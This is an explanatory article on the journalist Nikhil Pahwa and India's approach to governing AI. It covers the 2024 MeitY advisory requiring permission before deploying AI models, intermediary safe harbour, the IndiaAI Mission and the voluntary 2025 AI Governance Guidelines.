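# Nikhil Pahwa on India's approach to governing AI

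## Who Nikhil Pahwa is and how India makes rules for technology

Nikhil Pahwa, born in 1981, is an Indian journalist and digital rights campaigner. In 2008 he founded MediaNama, an online publication that he still edits. It covers Indian technology policy, including telecoms, payments, privacy, online speech and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Pahwa was arguing with Indian governments about their power over the internet long before they began drafting AI policy. India has no dedicated AI law, though one was under discussion in December 2026. Since 2024 the government has dealt with AI through letters to companies, amended rules for online platforms and a voluntary framework. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) handles most of this work.

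### A campaigner with clients

Before MediaNama, he spent two years editing ContentSutra, a site about India's digital media business. In *About*, Pahwa says he has written more than 6,000 articles. The CV on his website (Pahwa, 2025) lists three appearances before Parliament's Standing Committee on Information Technology.

Pahwa became known outside the trade through the fight over Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave people free access to websites Facebook had picked. Under this practice, called zero-rating, an operator charges nothing for some sites and the usual price for the rest. It conflicts with net neutrality, the principle that a network operator should treat all internet traffic alike. In October 2014, while Mark Zuckerberg was promoting the idea to India's leaders, Pahwa was already warning that "internet for all" meant "essentially Facebook for all", as Will Oremus (2020)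 recalled in *The Man Who Rallied India Against Facebook Worries Digital Nationalism Has Gone Too Far*.

In March 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published a consultation paper with 20 questions about services that run over the internet. Pahwa expected the regulator to side with the phone companies. His first reaction to the paper was "We're screwed," according to Waging Nonviolence's *How India saved the Internet* (2016). He gathered programmers, lawyers and policy specialists, and on 11 April they launched savetheinternet.in, which made it easy for visitors to send TRAI their answers. A comedy group made a video directing people to the site. By 24 April, 1.1 million Indians had written to the regulator.

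Facebook's argument for Free Basics had some merit. Zuckerberg said that 15 million people had come online through the service, and that half of its first-time internet users were paying for the full internet within 30 days. In December 2015, Pahwa replied in the Times of India that the company was "being disingenuous" when it called the service compatible with net neutrality, Fortune (2015) reported. In February 2016, TRAI barred operators from charging different prices for different internet services, which ended Free Basics in India, as Quartz recounted in *The lawyers, techies, and comedians who fought Facebook to keep India's internet free and open*.

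Pahwa's opponent in that campaign was a company, and the state handled the matter rather well. A regulator held a public consultation, a million people responded, and it ruled against one of the richest firms in the world. Pahwa had therefore seen a consultation work before he made his later complaints about them.

In 2016, Pahwa and some of the campaign's volunteers founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, which lobbies for digital rights. He chaired it until 2018, so its positions on AI are not necessarily his.

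Pahwa writes about AI in MediaNama, in a monthly Economic Times column called TechNik, and in a newsletter on Ghost, *Reasoned by Nikhil Pahwa*, with the tagline "The world after AI". Judging by its spring 2026 posts, little of the newsletter is about ministries. One post is about setting up an AI agent, and another is about why OpenAI was closing its video app Sora. He also writes opinion pieces for newspapers, including the Times of India.

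Pahwa also sells advice to companies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he advertises private briefings for leadership teams. He gives two examples, one on classified advertising for a large listed Indian technology company and one on payments for a large regulated payments company, but names neither company. He also invests in start-ups, advises a firm called Clairva.ai and founded another, Preasy.ai, in 2025. AI rules would apply to firms like these, so he has a stake in what the rules say, though this doesn't discredit what he says about the government.

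### What he had argued before 2024

"My mission is to build an internet ecosystem which is open, fair and competitive," Pahwa said in 2018, in FactorDaily's *Nikhil Pahwa on fighting India's internet battles*. The Free Basics dispute was mostly about fairness and competition. Pahwa had also been arguing with the government about openness for years.

In August 2012, during a wave of blocking orders, Pahwa tweeted that such blocks were growing in frequency and intensity, and that he did not attribute them to foolishness. "There is *intent*," he wrote. The tweet, quoted in *When #GOIBlocks, twitterati fly off their 'handles'* on the site of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, offered no evidence of that intent. Although he disliked blocking, he was willing to discuss how the state should do it, and by March 2013 he had written a MediaNama article on the subject, which Global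 Voices noted in *How India should approach website blocking* (2013).

Secrecy bothered Pahwa most. In the last week of 2014 the government told internet providers to block 32 websites, including GitHub, Vimeo and the Internet Archive, saying they hosted material from the extremist group ISIS. Many providers published the list of blocked sites, and the Centre for Internet and Society reported that Pahwa called this "a welcome move" because users do not normally find out. In 2015 he wrote an editorial titled "I don't know". On a podcast in spring 2026, transcribed in The Wire's *The Building of a Censorship Infrastructure*, he recalled what he didn't know: who had censored a given page, why, on whose order, under which law, how to reverse it and whom to ask.

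Pahwa also campaigned against Section 66A of the Information Technology Act between 2011 and 2015, according to his CV. The section made it a crime to send, among other things, an email meant to cause "annoyance or inconvenience", with up to three years in prison, according to the text that Global Voices printed. The Supreme Court struck it down in March 2015 in the Shreya Singhal case. According to WILMap, a Stanford database of laws on platform liability, the court found that the wording was vague and the police could misuse it.

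By 2020 Pahwa was more worried about the state than about Facebook. He told Oremus that there was "far more state control of the internet", which seriously threatened freedoms, and pointed to proposed rules that would make platforms hand over users' data. India had just banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. Pahwa thought the fears about Chinese surveillance were legitimate and the ban was reasonable as a temporary measure, but he called the decision purely political and said that India seemed to have "China envy". He also said he disliked the outcome of governments closing off their networks, but did not think they were acting without reason. He wanted democracies to agree on common norms for privacy, net neutrality and cyberattacks.

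Around the turn of 2024, Pahwa was writing about the lack of surveillance reform in India's new Telecom Act. He was also writing about AI by then, in a Times of India piece on deepfakes in the coming election and a post in which he called OpenAI's opening to military work "a worrying development". Those pieces dealt with what people might do with AI. Neither they nor his older arguments about blocking and surveillance make clear how he thought the Indian state should regulate it.

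### Acts, rules, advisories and guidelines

An Indian official who wants a technology company to do something can reach for one of several instruments, and they differ enormously in force.

An Act of Parliament has the most legal force of the rules India makes for technology. Both Houses vote on a bill, the President signs it, and the courts can later strike down any part that violates the Constitution. They did this to section 66A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which is the main Act for online services. A company that ignores an Act faces the penalties written into it. Section 69A of the IT Act, for example, lets the government order a platform to block content, and defying an order can mean up to seven years in prison. Pahwa complains that the government does not disclose whom it has blocked under 69A or why, and does not tell the user. An Act passed by a vote in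 Parliament can therefore still create a power that officials use in secret.

An Act leaves details to a ministry and specifies the subjects that the rules it makes may cover. MeitY made the current rules for online platforms in February 2021, replacing a set from 2011. The Centre for Internet and Society traced the powers MeitY used to sections 69A, 79 and 87 of the IT Act. The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, usually shortened to the IT Rules, are binding despite the word "Guidelines" in their name.

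Section 87 requires the government to lay rules before both Houses of Parliament, which can amend or annul them. If Parliament does nothing, the rules stand. In the 2026 interview Pahwa said that rules "have to be tabled before Parliament and approved", but they do not need a vote of approval. The check is therefore weaker than he implied, which if anything helps his case. A parliamentary committee on subordinate legislation is also supposed to examine rules, and Pahwa said he had heard no criticism of the IT Rules from it.

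The public is supposed to have a say through consultation. Pahwa says the government's pre-legislative consultation policy calls for ministries to allow at least 30 days for written comments and then publish them. MeitY did roughly that in 2018, when it put a draft amendment out for comment, received 171 responses and published them for counter-comments. But Sivasubramanian and Manish, writing for the Centre for Policy Research, a Delhi think tank, found no sign that the 2021 rules had the wide consultation such rules call for. The policy is not a statute, so a ministry that cuts the period short is not clearly breaking the law.

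That leaves the courts, which are slow. Pahwa's example is an amendment that would have let a government unit fact-check news about the government. The Bombay High Court struck it down, but he says this took a year, and that MeitY issued two more sets of rules in the meantime. By his count, the ministry has amended the IT Rules about seven times in five years. This argument is stronger than his one about intent in 2012 because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If a ministry can issue rules faster than courts can review them, an unlawful rule will stay in force for some time.

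An advisory has less legal force and is even quicker to issue. It is a letter in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. Parliament does not vote on it or receive it, and the ministry need not consult anyone. A company that ignores an advisory breaks the law only if the letter restates a duty that an Act or a rule already imposes. Companies tend to comply anyway. Pahwa says that officials summon platforms' managers to meetings, sometimes at very short notice, and harangue them until they stop pushing back. He names no one, because the conversations were private, so this claim rests on his word. It is plausible, though, because a firm that will soon need the ministry's goodwill has reason not to treat its letter as optional.

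Advisories are thus the purest case of executive discretion, in which ministers and officials decide what is required, of whom and when, without new legislation. In March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew it after sharp criticism, as Mohanty and Sahu (2024) describe in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*. A draft amendment to the IT Rules, released in March 2026 and analysed by the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), would change the legal status of advisories.

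Voluntary guidelines carry the least force. A ministry publishes principles and recommendations, and companies can ignore them without consequence. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released in November 2025, are of this type. *Human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026) explains that the guidelines leave binding rules to existing laws, including the IT Act, the data protection Act of 2023 and the criminal code. This approach is usually called light-touch regulation. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. Interviewees disagreed about whether voluntary promises have any effect, and one scholar complained that they "merely outlined a set of principles".

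### Safe harbour

So what happens to a platform that breaks the IT Rules? Mostly, it risks losing a protection.

In 2004 the police arrested Avnish Bajaj, chief executive of the auction site Baazee.com, because a user had offered an obscene video clip for sale on the site. *India intermediary liability regime a historic opportunity missed by the Supreme Court* (Sai Deepak, 2015) gives the case as an example of the problem Parliament meant to fix when it amended the IT Act in 2008. The amended section 79 shields an "intermediary" from liability for what its users post. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* defines intermediaries as entities that store or transmit data on behalf of others, including telecom companies, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks.

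This shield, known as the safe harbour, has conditions, which is why Lawfare calls the Indian model "conditional immunity". The platform must exercise due diligence, as defined in the IT Rules. It must also act once it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content or the government notifies it. In Shreya Singhal, the Supreme Court narrowed "actual knowledge" to mean a court order. Government notice remained a second trigger.

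Suppose a user of a social network posts a forged letter that makes a shopkeeper look like a swindler. The network did not write the letter and its terms of use forbid such posts, so section 79 protects it and only the user is liable. The shopkeeper complains to the network, but a complaint alone does not amount to actual knowledge. A court then orders the post's removal. If the network removes it within the time allowed, it keeps its protection. If not, the shopkeeper can sue the network as well as the user. The shopkeeper must still prove defamation, but the network can no longer use section 79 as a defence.

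The safe choice for a company with millions of posts and a small legal team in India is to delete whatever the government flags. Pahwa says the law has turned "carriers of our speech into censors of our speech". He grants that some material, such as intimate images shared without consent, should come down at once, but he objects to treating contestable speech the same way.

The scheme assumes that platforms carry content written by their users. With a chatbot, the user types a question and the company's model composes the answer, so it is hard to say whose content the answer is. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the IT Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. If the company behind a chatbot is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour for MeitY to threaten, and it would be responsible for the chatbot's output under ordinary law from the start. MeitY could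 ask Parliament to amend the Act or replace it with the Digital India Act, for which it published a blueprint in 2023 that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. In April 2023, however, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI.

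## March 2024: the permission advisory and the IndiaAI Mission

Seven months after telling Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, the government began applying the IT Rules to AI through advisories to platforms. MeitY sent two, in November and December 2023, about deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that pass for recordings of real people. The advisories relied on the rules' existing ban on impersonation, according to SFLC.in's *The Regulatory Pincer Choking Digital Expression*. The second, dated 26 December, concerned misinformation spread through deepfakes, according to IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI*. Both stayed close to the purpose of the IT Rules, which MeitY wrote for platforms that host users' content, such as a fake video of a politician.

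Chatbots fit the rules less well. In November 2023 a user posted a screenshot in which Google's chatbot Bard described OpIndia, a pro-government website, as biased and unreliable. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, responded that bias in AI platforms violated the IT Rules, according to Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*. In February 2024 someone asked Bard's successor, Gemini, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It replied that he "had been accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". A journalist tagged Chandrasekhar on X, and in less than 12 hours the minister alleged "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and of several provisions of the criminal code. The Wire reported that he did not explain how. It summarised Gemini's answer as a yes, but the wording in Scroll.in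 is much more hedged.

### Fifteen days

On 1 March, MeitY issued a new advisory. Companies now needed the government's "explicit permission" before offering any "unreliable" AI model to "users on the Indian Internet", as Sinha (2024) reported in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. The requirement also covered models still being tested. Companies had to use a pop-up to warn users that the answers could be wrong. They also had to keep their models from showing bias or threatening the integrity of elections, and to label synthetic content with identifiers that could reveal its creator. They had to comply immediately and report to MeitY on what they had done.

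MeitY had not defined "under-testing" or "unreliable". Developers, founders and lawyers pointed out in Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory* that the ministry had also not defined "platform" or set a standard for testing models for bias.

Three days later, ministers began adding exceptions. Chandrasekhar posted on X that only large platforms needed permission and that startups did not. The Wire (2024) reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, told a press conference that the advisory would not apply to platforms working in healthcare or agriculture. The letter itself contained none of these exceptions. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India’s New AI Advisory* (2024) noted that the text made no distinction by size, so the only basis for the startup exemption was Chandrasekhar's post.

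On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory. The new text dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept most of the rest, according to the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan. Companies could now release unreliable models without permission, provided they warned users. They still had to comply immediately with the duties on bias, elections and the labelling of synthetic content. The new advisory was still based on the due diligence duties in the IT Rules, as AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) explains.

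The new advisory covered all intermediaries, but according to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*, MeitY sent it to only eight: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not on the list. MeitY seems to have written to the companies it already dealt with as hosts of users' posts, although the advisory was largely about AI products.

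The replacement advisory was still in force in November 2024, according to Carnegie India (2024). Its formal status in December 2026 is unconfirmed, but the government has not disowned the approach. Law School Policy Review (2026) recounts that the government told the upper house of Parliament in submissions that complying with its advisories was important. In those advisories, the government treated companies offering AI services as intermediaries and advised them on how to keep their safe harbour.

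### What Pahwa said at the time

Pahwa spoke to Scroll.in in the days after the first letter about Gemini and who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. He didn't discuss whether MeitY had the power to issue the letter, or whether its terms were too vague.

Pahwa said a chatbot's answer depends on what the user typed, the data and weights behind the model, and chance. The user, the developer and the algorithm all contribute to it, and nobody has settled who owns the result. He also argued that a conversation with a chatbot is private, and that anyone who posts a screenshot of it has published the answer. "The chatbot did not make the information public," he said. He argued that making the developer liable for an answer given to one user would "harm the development of publicly-usable AI in the country".

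He returned to the subject that July, when people on Twitter were angry that Meta's chatbot had told jokes about Hindu gods. He and his colleagues tried the chatbot and found that it sometimes joked and sometimes declined. Pahwa (2024), in *About offensive AI outputs*, explained that a chatbot composes each answer afresh and so will never be fully accurate or reliable. Users can also get it to break its instructions. He wrote "We don't know" about who should be liable, and he expected regulation eventually.

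These remarks support a stronger objection to the March advisory than the one he made. If no chatbot is fully reliable, the permission requirement for "unreliable" models covered every model on the market, and MeitY could have enforced it against any company it chose. The minister's exemptions made the problem worse, because in practice the rule then applied to whomever he named.

His point about privacy is weaker. Gemini's answer about Modi went to one person, but a chatbot gives similar answers to millions of people, and together those answers could influence opinion as much as a newspaper does. Payaswini Upadhyay, who interviewed a lawyer about the advisory for NDTV Profit, said roughly the same thing, that the responses have the power to influence ordinary users. Pahwa is right that the person who posts a screenshot has published something, but that doesn't make the model's answers to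 everyone else a private matter.

### Ignoring the letter

MeitY could not have punished a company solely for keeping its chatbot running in India after 1 March without asking permission, because the IT Rules did not require a licence for AI models.

The ministry would have needed to allege a failure of due diligence. Rule 3(1)(b) requires an intermediary to make reasonable efforts to stop users from sharing unlawful material, which is hard to read as a duty to have a model approved. Prateek Waghre, then executive director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, told Scroll.in that the rules "don't say anything about bias" either. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argued that the rule concerns information from third parties. In his view, a chatbot that has learned from millions of opinions about the prime minister is not passing on any one person's opinion when it answers.

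The two sides would then be arguing about safe harbour, which the company could claim only by accepting an intermediary's duties. The Internet Governance Project observed that the IT Rules do not explicitly count AI models as either intermediaries or publishers, so the company could argue either way. Even without safe harbour, it would be liable only if a particular answer broke a particular law, and a sentence reporting what some experts think of Modi's policies is unlikely to do so.

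A court would then have to decide what legal force the letter had. SFLC.in reports that legal experts thought the permission requirement went far beyond MeitY's powers under the IT Act. Rahul Matthan, also a partner at Trilegal, was less sure. He strongly opposed the policy, telling NDTV Profit that any form of prior approval would be the "death knell" of AI in India. But he thought that the advisory followed logically from the 2021 rules, and that a court would not disregard it just because MeitY had not issued it as a regulation. His argument is plausible for the parts that restated existing duties, but less convincing for the permission requirement, because the rules contained no such requirement. The first letter lasted two weeks, which was too short for a court to settle the question.

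So the company would have had a good case. But Matthan said none of his clients would "have the courage" to tell MeitY that they were waiting for formal rules laid before Parliament. Lawyers like him used to advise only on laws and regulations, but now they advise on advisories too.

The fear is easy to explain. MeitY had warned of criminal action against companies that did not comply, according to Outlook Business' *AI Advisory Applicable on Big Platforms, Not on Start-Ups*. King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024) recounts that in a second post on 4 March, Chandrasekhar mentioned criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour, and suggested that companies could reduce the risk by asking permission first. Even a company that thought it would probably win in court might not want its head of India to be the test case, since the police had previously arrested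 the chief executive of Baazee.com over a clip that a user put up for sale.

Large companies also have other business with the ministry. That same weekend, Google was in trouble for removing apps by ten Indian developers from its app store in a dispute over fees. According to The Wire's March report, Vaishnaw said he had spoken to the company four or five times in one day and that it had "agreed to cooperate". Some of the apps were back by Saturday afternoon. There is no evidence that either side linked the two matters, but Google had a good reason not to fight the minister over a chatbot while it was asking for his patience over its app store.

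In 2026, Pahwa told The Wire that platforms were partly to blame for not pushing back against orders to remove content. He said their job is to protect their users' speech, but they have so many users that losing one hardly matters to them.

His criticism of advisories as such also dates from 2026. By then MeitY had proposed that platforms must obey its advisories to keep safe harbour, as Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) describes, and Pahwa called this a way to bypass Parliament. The proposal suggests that the earlier letters were not binding, since MeitY would hardly need a new rule to give them a force they already had. Yet the ministry had been writing as if its advisories were binding. In one on obscene content, apparently from December 2025, it warned that failures of due diligence "shall result in the loss of the exemption from liability", according to LexisNexis, although courts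 normally decide whether a company has lost its exemption.

### The case for the advisory

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras called the first letter timely because India was weeks away from a general election and anyone could now make a convincing fake recording of a candidate. In *Beyond the AI Advisory*, CeRAI cited the number of generative AI tools already in wide use and the urgent need for guardrails, though it also wanted more consultation. An Act would have taken far too long. Even Matthan, who wanted MeitY to act through regulations, accepted that technology moves so fast that people will have to rely on some advisories.

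The ministers also played the letter down. Vaishnaw said it was not a "regulatory framework", only advice to "test your model before launching". Chandrasekhar called the permission process an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. Neither description is convincing. "Explicit permission" is an odd phrase for advice, and safe harbour does not depend on MeitY's approval, so it is unclear how that approval would have protected companies.

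Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the quick withdrawal as a sign of agility. This is partly right, because MeitY fixed most of its mistake in 15 days, and a bad Act would have lasted much longer. But MeitY heard the objections only after it had told companies to comply.

The election was a good reason to act quickly on deepfakes but a poor reason to require permission for models. Matthan pointed out that nobody can fully test a general-purpose model, and that no official would want to approve one, because whoever signed for it would lose their job if it later produced something outrageous. The requirement would therefore have amounted to a ban on new models for as long as it lasted. Matthan preferred to let companies release models after rigorous testing and have the government tell them quickly when something went wrong. Google had already paused Gemini's image generator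 after public complaints. Upadhyay objected that officials could use such a system to dictate answers they liked. Matthan replied that prior approval has the same problem and also blocks the model entirely.

The government also had more time than the ministers implied. A 30-day consultation that opened on 1 March would have closed on 31 March, almost three weeks before voting began on 19 April. MeitY could have consulted the public on a short rule on labelling deepfakes and still had time to issue it before the vote.

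### The IndiaAI Mission

While MeitY was rewriting its letter in early March 2024, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). That is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion at the time, to be spent over five years. The mission funds computing power, Indian models, datasets, applications, skills, startups and work on safety.

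Computing came first. Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), which few Indian startups or universities can afford. Under the Mission, private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government subsidises what approved users pay for them. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, said the shared facility had 18,693 GPUs by March 2025, nearly nine times the capacity behind the Chinese model DeepSeek. The comparison is flattering because India has to divide its chips among many users, whereas DeepSeek's developers could use all of theirs on one model.

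Moneycontrol's *GoI's Rs 10,000 crore plan for a 'sovereign AI' computing infrastructure* argued early on that buying computing was not the best use of public funds. Low use of the Mission's datasets gives some support to the worry that supply will exceed demand. By December 2025, the Mission's data platform, AIKosh, had averaged fewer than five downloads per item. The Press Information Bureau reported 26,000 downloads across more than 5,500 datasets and 251 models.

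The government funds models by inviting proposals and choosing among them, and it received more than 500. Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* reported that the first four winners were the startups Sarvam, Soket AI, Gan AI and Gnani AI. According to The Ken's *Make India Competitive Again*, the plan was to have plenty of competition and not pick winners in advance, but the government chose Sarvam while other shortlisted firms were still waiting for a call. Sarvam then used its new status to seek up to $100 million from private investors. An early public grant can therefore also determine which firms get private money.

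Twenty proposals have since been approved, and the first models are out. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* lists two from Sarvam, both open source, with about 32 billion and 106 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, has built a 17-billion-parameter model that handles 22 Indian languages, and Gnani has built a voice system.

Sarvam's larger model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 98.6 on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. That put it level with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. This is a real achievement for a startup with a fraction of OpenAI's money, but it does not put India near the front, because leading models were scoring close to the maximum on both tests well before 2026 and GPT-OSS-120B was never OpenAI's best model.

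The Mission also funds safety work. By July 2026 the government had approved 13 projects on responsible AI as part of its effort against deepfakes, according to *Meta, X, Google Mandated To Remove Deepfake Content In 3 Hours Now* (Ghosh, 2026). Outlook Business, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government had also been considering nearly doubling the Mission's budget, to about Rs 20,000 crore. The brokerage Bernstein warned that global technology giants might still sideline the effort.

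### Who needs an Indian model?

No comment by Pahwa has turned up on the Mission or on the aim of a sovereign Indian model. The closest is a post about the closure of Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter, in which he discussed whether India needs protectionism to build its own Google or WhatsApp. A view on protecting social networks would not show what he thinks about funding language models.

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, argues for a sovereign model by comparing India's position to colonial trade. He said in Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) that India used to export raw cotton and import finished cloth, and now exports data and imports intelligence. He has an obvious interest in the argument because the government is paying his company to build the alternative, but others without that interest share the worry. ISAS (2026), a research institute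 in Singapore, warned that models like DeepSeek could displace the low-cost services on which India's IT industry depends. It looked for a middle path between building everything at home and relying on foreign models.

The March advisory supplies another argument for an Indian model. Matthan warned that cautious companies might withdraw their models from India until they had permission, and many Indian startups had built their products on those models. A domestic model would still be available if that happened, although the threat to India's supply of AI would have come from MeitY.

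The same ministry would also oversee an Indian model. Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the taxi company Ola, released his chatbot Krutrim to the public four days before the first advisory. He promoted it by contrasting its answer that India had been a country before British rule with ChatGPT's answer that India had not been a unified country in the modern sense. The historian Aditya Mukherjee told Scroll.in that Krutrim's answer was wrong. A company can build a patriotic chatbot without help from the state, but a startup that needs public money and subsidised chips for its next model has even less reason than Google to risk an answer that a minister might dislike.

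The government could reduce that dependence by attaching better conditions to the money. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) proposes "public money, public code", under which models built with public funds would be open for others to use. It also recommends that the government make these models easier to find and deploy, because developers have ignored many good open models from universities. Other developers could then copy a state-funded model and change its answers without asking the company that built it or the ministry that paid for it.

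## 2025: the subcommittee report and the voluntary Guidelines

On 9 November 2023, almost four months before it sent its permission letter in March 2024, MeitY set up a subcommittee of its advisers to work out how India should govern AI. The subcommittee sat under an advisory group chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. According to USISPF (2025), a US-India business forum, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whose Centre for Responsible AI called the March letter timely, headed the subcommittee. Yet the subcommittee's report, published on 6 January 2025, contained no permission requirement.

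### Gaps in the existing law

The subcommittee began with a review of India's existing laws that Rautray's *AI Governance Guidelines* describes as a "gap analysis". It looked at deepfakes, cybersecurity, copyright and discrimination, and mostly concluded that existing law covered the harms but the authorities would struggle to enforce the law. For example, using a fake video to impersonate someone is already illegal, so the harder task is to detect the fake and find its maker. But the subcommittee could not say with confidence whether a company infringes copyright by training a model on protected works, or whether anyone owns what the model produces.

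The subcommittee was also worried about coordination. The central bank supervises lenders, health authorities supervise hospitals and MeitY deals with platforms, but they may all face the same underlying model. The subcommittee therefore proposed a "whole-of-government" approach, with a coordination committee at the top. The committee would include officials, regulators, industry experts and academics, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. A technical secretariat would do the research. The Centre for Internet and Society welcomed the approach.

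The secretariat would also run a database of AI incidents. If a hospital reported that its diagnostic software misread scans from one type of machine, other hospitals with that machine could check their own results before more patients got the wrong diagnosis. The subcommittee wanted the database to prevent further harm, not to assign blame, and it expected private companies to report voluntarily. Voluntary reporting is sensible for a hospital that bought faulty software, but the seller has much less reason to report, since a frank account of its failure could help a customer sue.

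The most ambitious proposals were "techno-legal", meaning that engineers would build legal requirements into the technology. One proposal was to give everyone involved in making and spreading content a unique digital identity, so that investigators could trace a deepfake from the tool that generated it to the account that posted it. This would help victims of abusive deepfakes, but it would also let investigators identify anonymous satirists who had broken no law.

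Officials usually described India's approach as loose. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, observed that several of the recommendations might depart from that approach if the government implemented them.

### Comments and a new committee

MeitY accepted comments until 27 February 2025, giving the public 52 days rather than the 30 that Pahwa says the government's consultation policy calls for. Khaitan & Co (2025) put the number of submissions at more than 2,500, compared with 171 for the draft IT Rules amendment of 2018.

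The responses conflicted. The Internet Governance Project, in *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), objected even to the term "AI", preferring "advanced machine learning", and argued that many of the concerns were common to digital technology in general. It thought people could already challenge gender discrimination by an AI system under existing law. According to The Wire, the Internet Freedom Foundation wanted stronger protection against surveillance and discrimination, and binding duties for high-risk systems.

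In July 2025 MeitY formed a second committee, also led by Ravindran, to write the final version. Its members included Rahul Matthan, the lawyer who had called prior approval the "death knell" of AI in India. MeitY released the committee's work on 5 November 2025.

### Seven principles and no new law

The committee based the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on seven principles, or sutras, which it adapted from an August 2025 report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

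Few people would dispute six of these. "Innovation over restraint" is more contentious because it means regulators should favour innovation in close cases. The committee did qualify it: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Other things are seldom equal, so a regulator who sees a real risk could still act. The government press office's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists the prioritising of innovation over restraint as one of three key takeaways, without the qualification.

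On legislation, the committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. India would rely mostly on existing law. The IT Act and the criminal code cover impersonation by deepfake, for instance, and the data protection Act governs the use of personal data to train models without consent. India would regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. The law firm JSA (2025) told its clients that sector regulators would keep the lead on rules and enforcement in their own fields. On 30 October 2026, for example, the telecom regulator released draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks that were built on the seven principles, according to *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026).

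Beyond obeying the law, the committee asked companies to adopt voluntary commitments, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. It added that some of these measures might become mandatory "as the industry matures", but gave no date or criteria for the change. JSA advised companies to use the "strategic window" before binding rules arrived to regulate themselves.

The committee proposed that three bodies run the system. An AI Governance Group would coordinate ministries and regulators, and a Technology & Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had already created under the IndiaAI Mission, would test systems, do research and draft standards. Sector regulators would keep the power to enforce, so people harmed by an AI system could not seek a remedy from any of the three bodies.

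### The changes left for later

The committee did find problems with the law, the best example being prenatal testing. India restricts this testing to prevent sex-selective abortion, and the committee warned that someone could use AI that analyses radiology images to determine the sex of a foetus. It wanted the government to review the relevant Act with that risk in mind.

The Guidelines' most awkward finding for MeitY was that safe harbour under section 79 of the IT Act does not appear to cover many AI systems that generate or modify content. The Act defines intermediaries broadly enough to include cyber cafes, but section 79 protects only services that do not select or modify what they transmit. If the committee is right, many of the AI companies that MeitY warned in 2024 about losing this protection never had it. The committee recommended amending the Act to specify how it classifies AI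 systems and who is liable for them. It favoured graded liability, based on what a company does, how risky that is and whether the company took due care.

Ravindran's committee left copyright to another committee, which the commerce ministry's industry department had set up in April 2025. Indian law allows "fair dealing" with protected works for private or personal use, including research, but not for commercial purposes, so fair dealing may not cover training a commercial model. Ravindran's committee suggested an exception for text and data mining, along with some protection for copyright holders.

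The action plan called for suggestions for legal amendments in the short term, the amendments themselves in the medium term and new laws in the long term. But as early as July 2026, S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary who signed the foreword, said the time had probably come "to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

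### What changed between January and November

A news report published on LexisNexis, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), called the final text "a significantly changed revision" of the January draft. Both documents rely on existing law, voluntary commitments and incident reporting, so the overall direction stayed the same, although the emphasis changed.

The principle "Innovation over restraint" was new in November. One of the January report's eight principles covered privacy and security. The November text mentions privacy repeatedly but no longer makes it a separate principle. The subcommittee had also wanted a group to propose measures for the planned Digital India Act, whereas the later committee preferred targeted amendments to the old IT Act. The later committee also replaced the January report's coordination committee and secretariat with its own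 three bodies.

The committee still wanted watermarks and other labels for AI-generated material, and a group of experts to develop standards for them. But it acknowledged that people who mean harm can get around such tools, and that tracing content poses risks to citizens' privacy. This is a clear improvement on January, when the subcommittee was more confident about tracing a deepfake throughout its life cycle.

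### To wait or to legislate

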